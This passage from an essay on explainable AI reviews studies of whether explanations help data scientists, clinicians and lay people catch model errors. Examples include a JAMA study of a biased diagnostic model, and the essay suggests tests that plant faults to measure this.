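The eleven participants together found 11 of a possible 44 faults. They did much better on a question that depended more on general knowledge than on reading charts. Ten of them saw the problem with using 1994 data to train a model for use today.

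The age fault shows how a faithful explanation can fail. The model had learned that people aged 38 were more likely to earn a lot, and the chart accurately showed this as a spike at that age. Yet seven of the eleven did not realise from the chart that something was wrong with the records.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and that some trusted the tools for being publicly available and producing pictures. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious. They did so even when the explanations were nonsensical, though this was less common among more experienced participants.

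Eleven people are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer tools may be clearer. Still, a bank should not assume that a note to a loan officer is correct because a specialist wrote it. Someone who misreads a spike at age 38 could as easily misread the second bank's Shapley values. The bank could test its specialists the same way, by planting faults in old loan records and counting how many they find.

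People who help design an explanation method do not necessarily understand it. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about methods they helped create.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A common argument for explanations is that they let professionals overrule a model that relies on the wrong things. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

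According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with cases without AI. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, between two and three times the size of that gain, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

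The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw this faithful sign of the bias still made more mistakes than they did without AI.

This seems to conflict with the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, in which saliency maps helped radiologists overrule a system when it was wrong. The results may differ because radiologists interpret images all day, while other clinicians may not recognise that a highlighted area is a bad reason for a diagnosis. A sentence such as "the model thinks this is heart failure because the patient's bones are thin" might have alerted more of them. That is a guess, but a hospital could test it by giving one group of clinicians the highlights and another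 the sentence.

Explanations can also lead people to overrule a system that is right. *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?* (Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which people classified texts with an algorithm's help. When the texts were complex, participants followed the algorithm even when it made errors. But they rejected its correct advice when its explanations were inconsistent, presumably because they took the inconsistency as a sign that the advice was wrong.

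It makes sense for the hospital to check the model for bias before clinicians see it. Comparing the model's error rates for patients over and under 80 might reveal the problem without anyone having to interpret a highlighted picture during a shift.

### Learning a rule and applying it unaided

The people in these experiments received explanations or looked for faults with a tool. An officer who has to formulate explanations herself must learn something from the explanations she receives and apply it to the next case, which is closer to Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

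Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported in 2018 that a machine could teach people in this way. Their participants could not work out a relational rule (one about how things are connected, such as "grandparent") from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that a program had learned. The second bank's pattern, in which either problem is acceptable but not both, might likewise be hard to find in old files but easy to use once someone has stated it.

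Later experiments suggest that this result holds only for some rules, worded in some ways. The overly complex explanations that Ai tested in 2020 did not help people, and neither did the plain-English explanations of circuit faults that language models later wrote. Fluent wording evidently did not make up for whatever made the circuit task hard.

The circuit result is important for banks that plan to let a language model write their explanations, because it comes from people who had to use the text. Mayne and colleagues got more favourable results in 2026, but their predictors were language models. A language model can keep track of eight weights and multiply them correctly, which Goldstein and colleagues' participants could not do. An explanation that contains the right information may therefore help a language model but overload a person.

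The proposal by Meske and colleagues to let language models explain other systems' outputs to nurses still needs a test of this kind. They chose nursing staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds, which is a good way to learn the needs an explanation has to meet. To find out whether the explanations help, researchers could give some nurses recommended doses with a language model's explanations and others the recommendations alone. They could make a few of the recommendations deliberately wrong and count how many of these each group caught. Asking the nurses which version they preferred would not show whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

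### What people ask for

Lay people have fairly specific wishes for explanations. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, showed 32 people several forms of explanation for four situations: buying a house, riding in a self-driving car, checking their risk of diabetes and preparing for an exam. The participants chose, ranked and discussed the forms that would help them with particular goals.

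They found "if … then" rules easy to understand. They had trouble with tree diagrams, as did the participants in Bell and colleagues' study, and with charts of how two inputs interact. The trouble with interaction charts is a problem for the second bank, because its refused applicant most needs to know how debts and missed payments interact. A rule in words, such as "we lend to people with either problem but not both", might explain this better than a chart.

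People who wanted to improve their own result asked for explanations based on things they could control. A refusal letter that mentions only an old missed payment would not satisfy them. To judge whether a system was biased, people wanted to know whether it performed equally well for minority groups, which requires information about error rates rather than any single output.

Participants said they might not need an explanation when they agreed with the system, except to feel more confident. When they disagreed, they wanted to verify the decision and perhaps check the inputs. This saves time, but it offers little protection against a mistake that looks right, because a clinician persuaded by a biased model has no reason to ask for an explanation.

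Werz and colleagues found that lay people also want to know who is behind a system. They held focus groups with 26 people, half of them students, about three fictional apps, one that chose investments, one that identified mushrooms and one that selected music. One participant wondered whether the mushroom app's advice came from a neighbour who had scanned an encyclopaedia or from the German Society for Mushroom Research. People asked how the investment app's makers earned their money and whether an independent body had certified the app.

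They cared less about such assurances for the music app, where a mistake would only mean hearing a bad song, but worried about what would happen to recordings of their voices. They still wanted to know how the app had reached a result. One participant thought that publishing the code would be useless to people outside IT, and wanted to know which keywords or what tone of voice had led to the choice.

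Much of this goes beyond explainability. The question "Who made this, and who vouches for it?" is close to the one about responsibility that Floridi and colleagues included in explicability, and even a perfect explanation of how the app recognises a death cap would not answer it. Werz and colleagues caution that what people say in a discussion may differ from what they do. Users of online services, for example, often say they care about privacy but do little to protect it.

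Professionals are less uniformly keen on explanations. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted.

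These users wanted a specialist within reach, which complicates the demand that users should manage without one. Some also had to explain the AI to somebody else, so they needed more than an explanation that satisfied them. All 18 had postgraduate degrees and were mid-career or later, and many had built systems themselves. A loan officer may find it harder to reach an engineer or to know what to ask.

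### Feeling informed and deciding better

Several findings suggest that people's preferences among explanations do not predict their performance, so a bank could not simply give people the explanations they like. In Goldstein and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the short model and its weights were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the long model without weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the model any more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

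Werz and colleagues mention a similar mismatch between studies of different kinds of explanation. In one study, users preferred explanations of single outputs to explanations of the whole model, however important the task was. In another, business students who received an explanation of how a whole forecasting system worked used its advice less and predicted demand for products significantly less well. Together these results give some support to explaining single outputs, but the study of preferences could not have shown that explaining the whole model might do harm.

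Bell and colleagues review research showing that explanations can make people more confident while hardly improving their final decisions. In one workplace, people preferred a system with explanations they couldn't make sense of over one with no explanations. Goldstein and colleagues cite a related finding that people become more willing to use a system if they can adjust it, even when the adjustments have no effect.

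A bank that only asks its loan officers whether they like the model's explanations might therefore keep useless ones. It would learn more by giving the officers old applications that the model is known to have judged wrongly, showing the explanations to only half of them, and counting how many mistakes each group corrects. It would also need to include applications the model judged correctly and count how often each group overrules it, because an explanation that merely makes officers suspicious of the model would also lead them to correct more of its mistakes.
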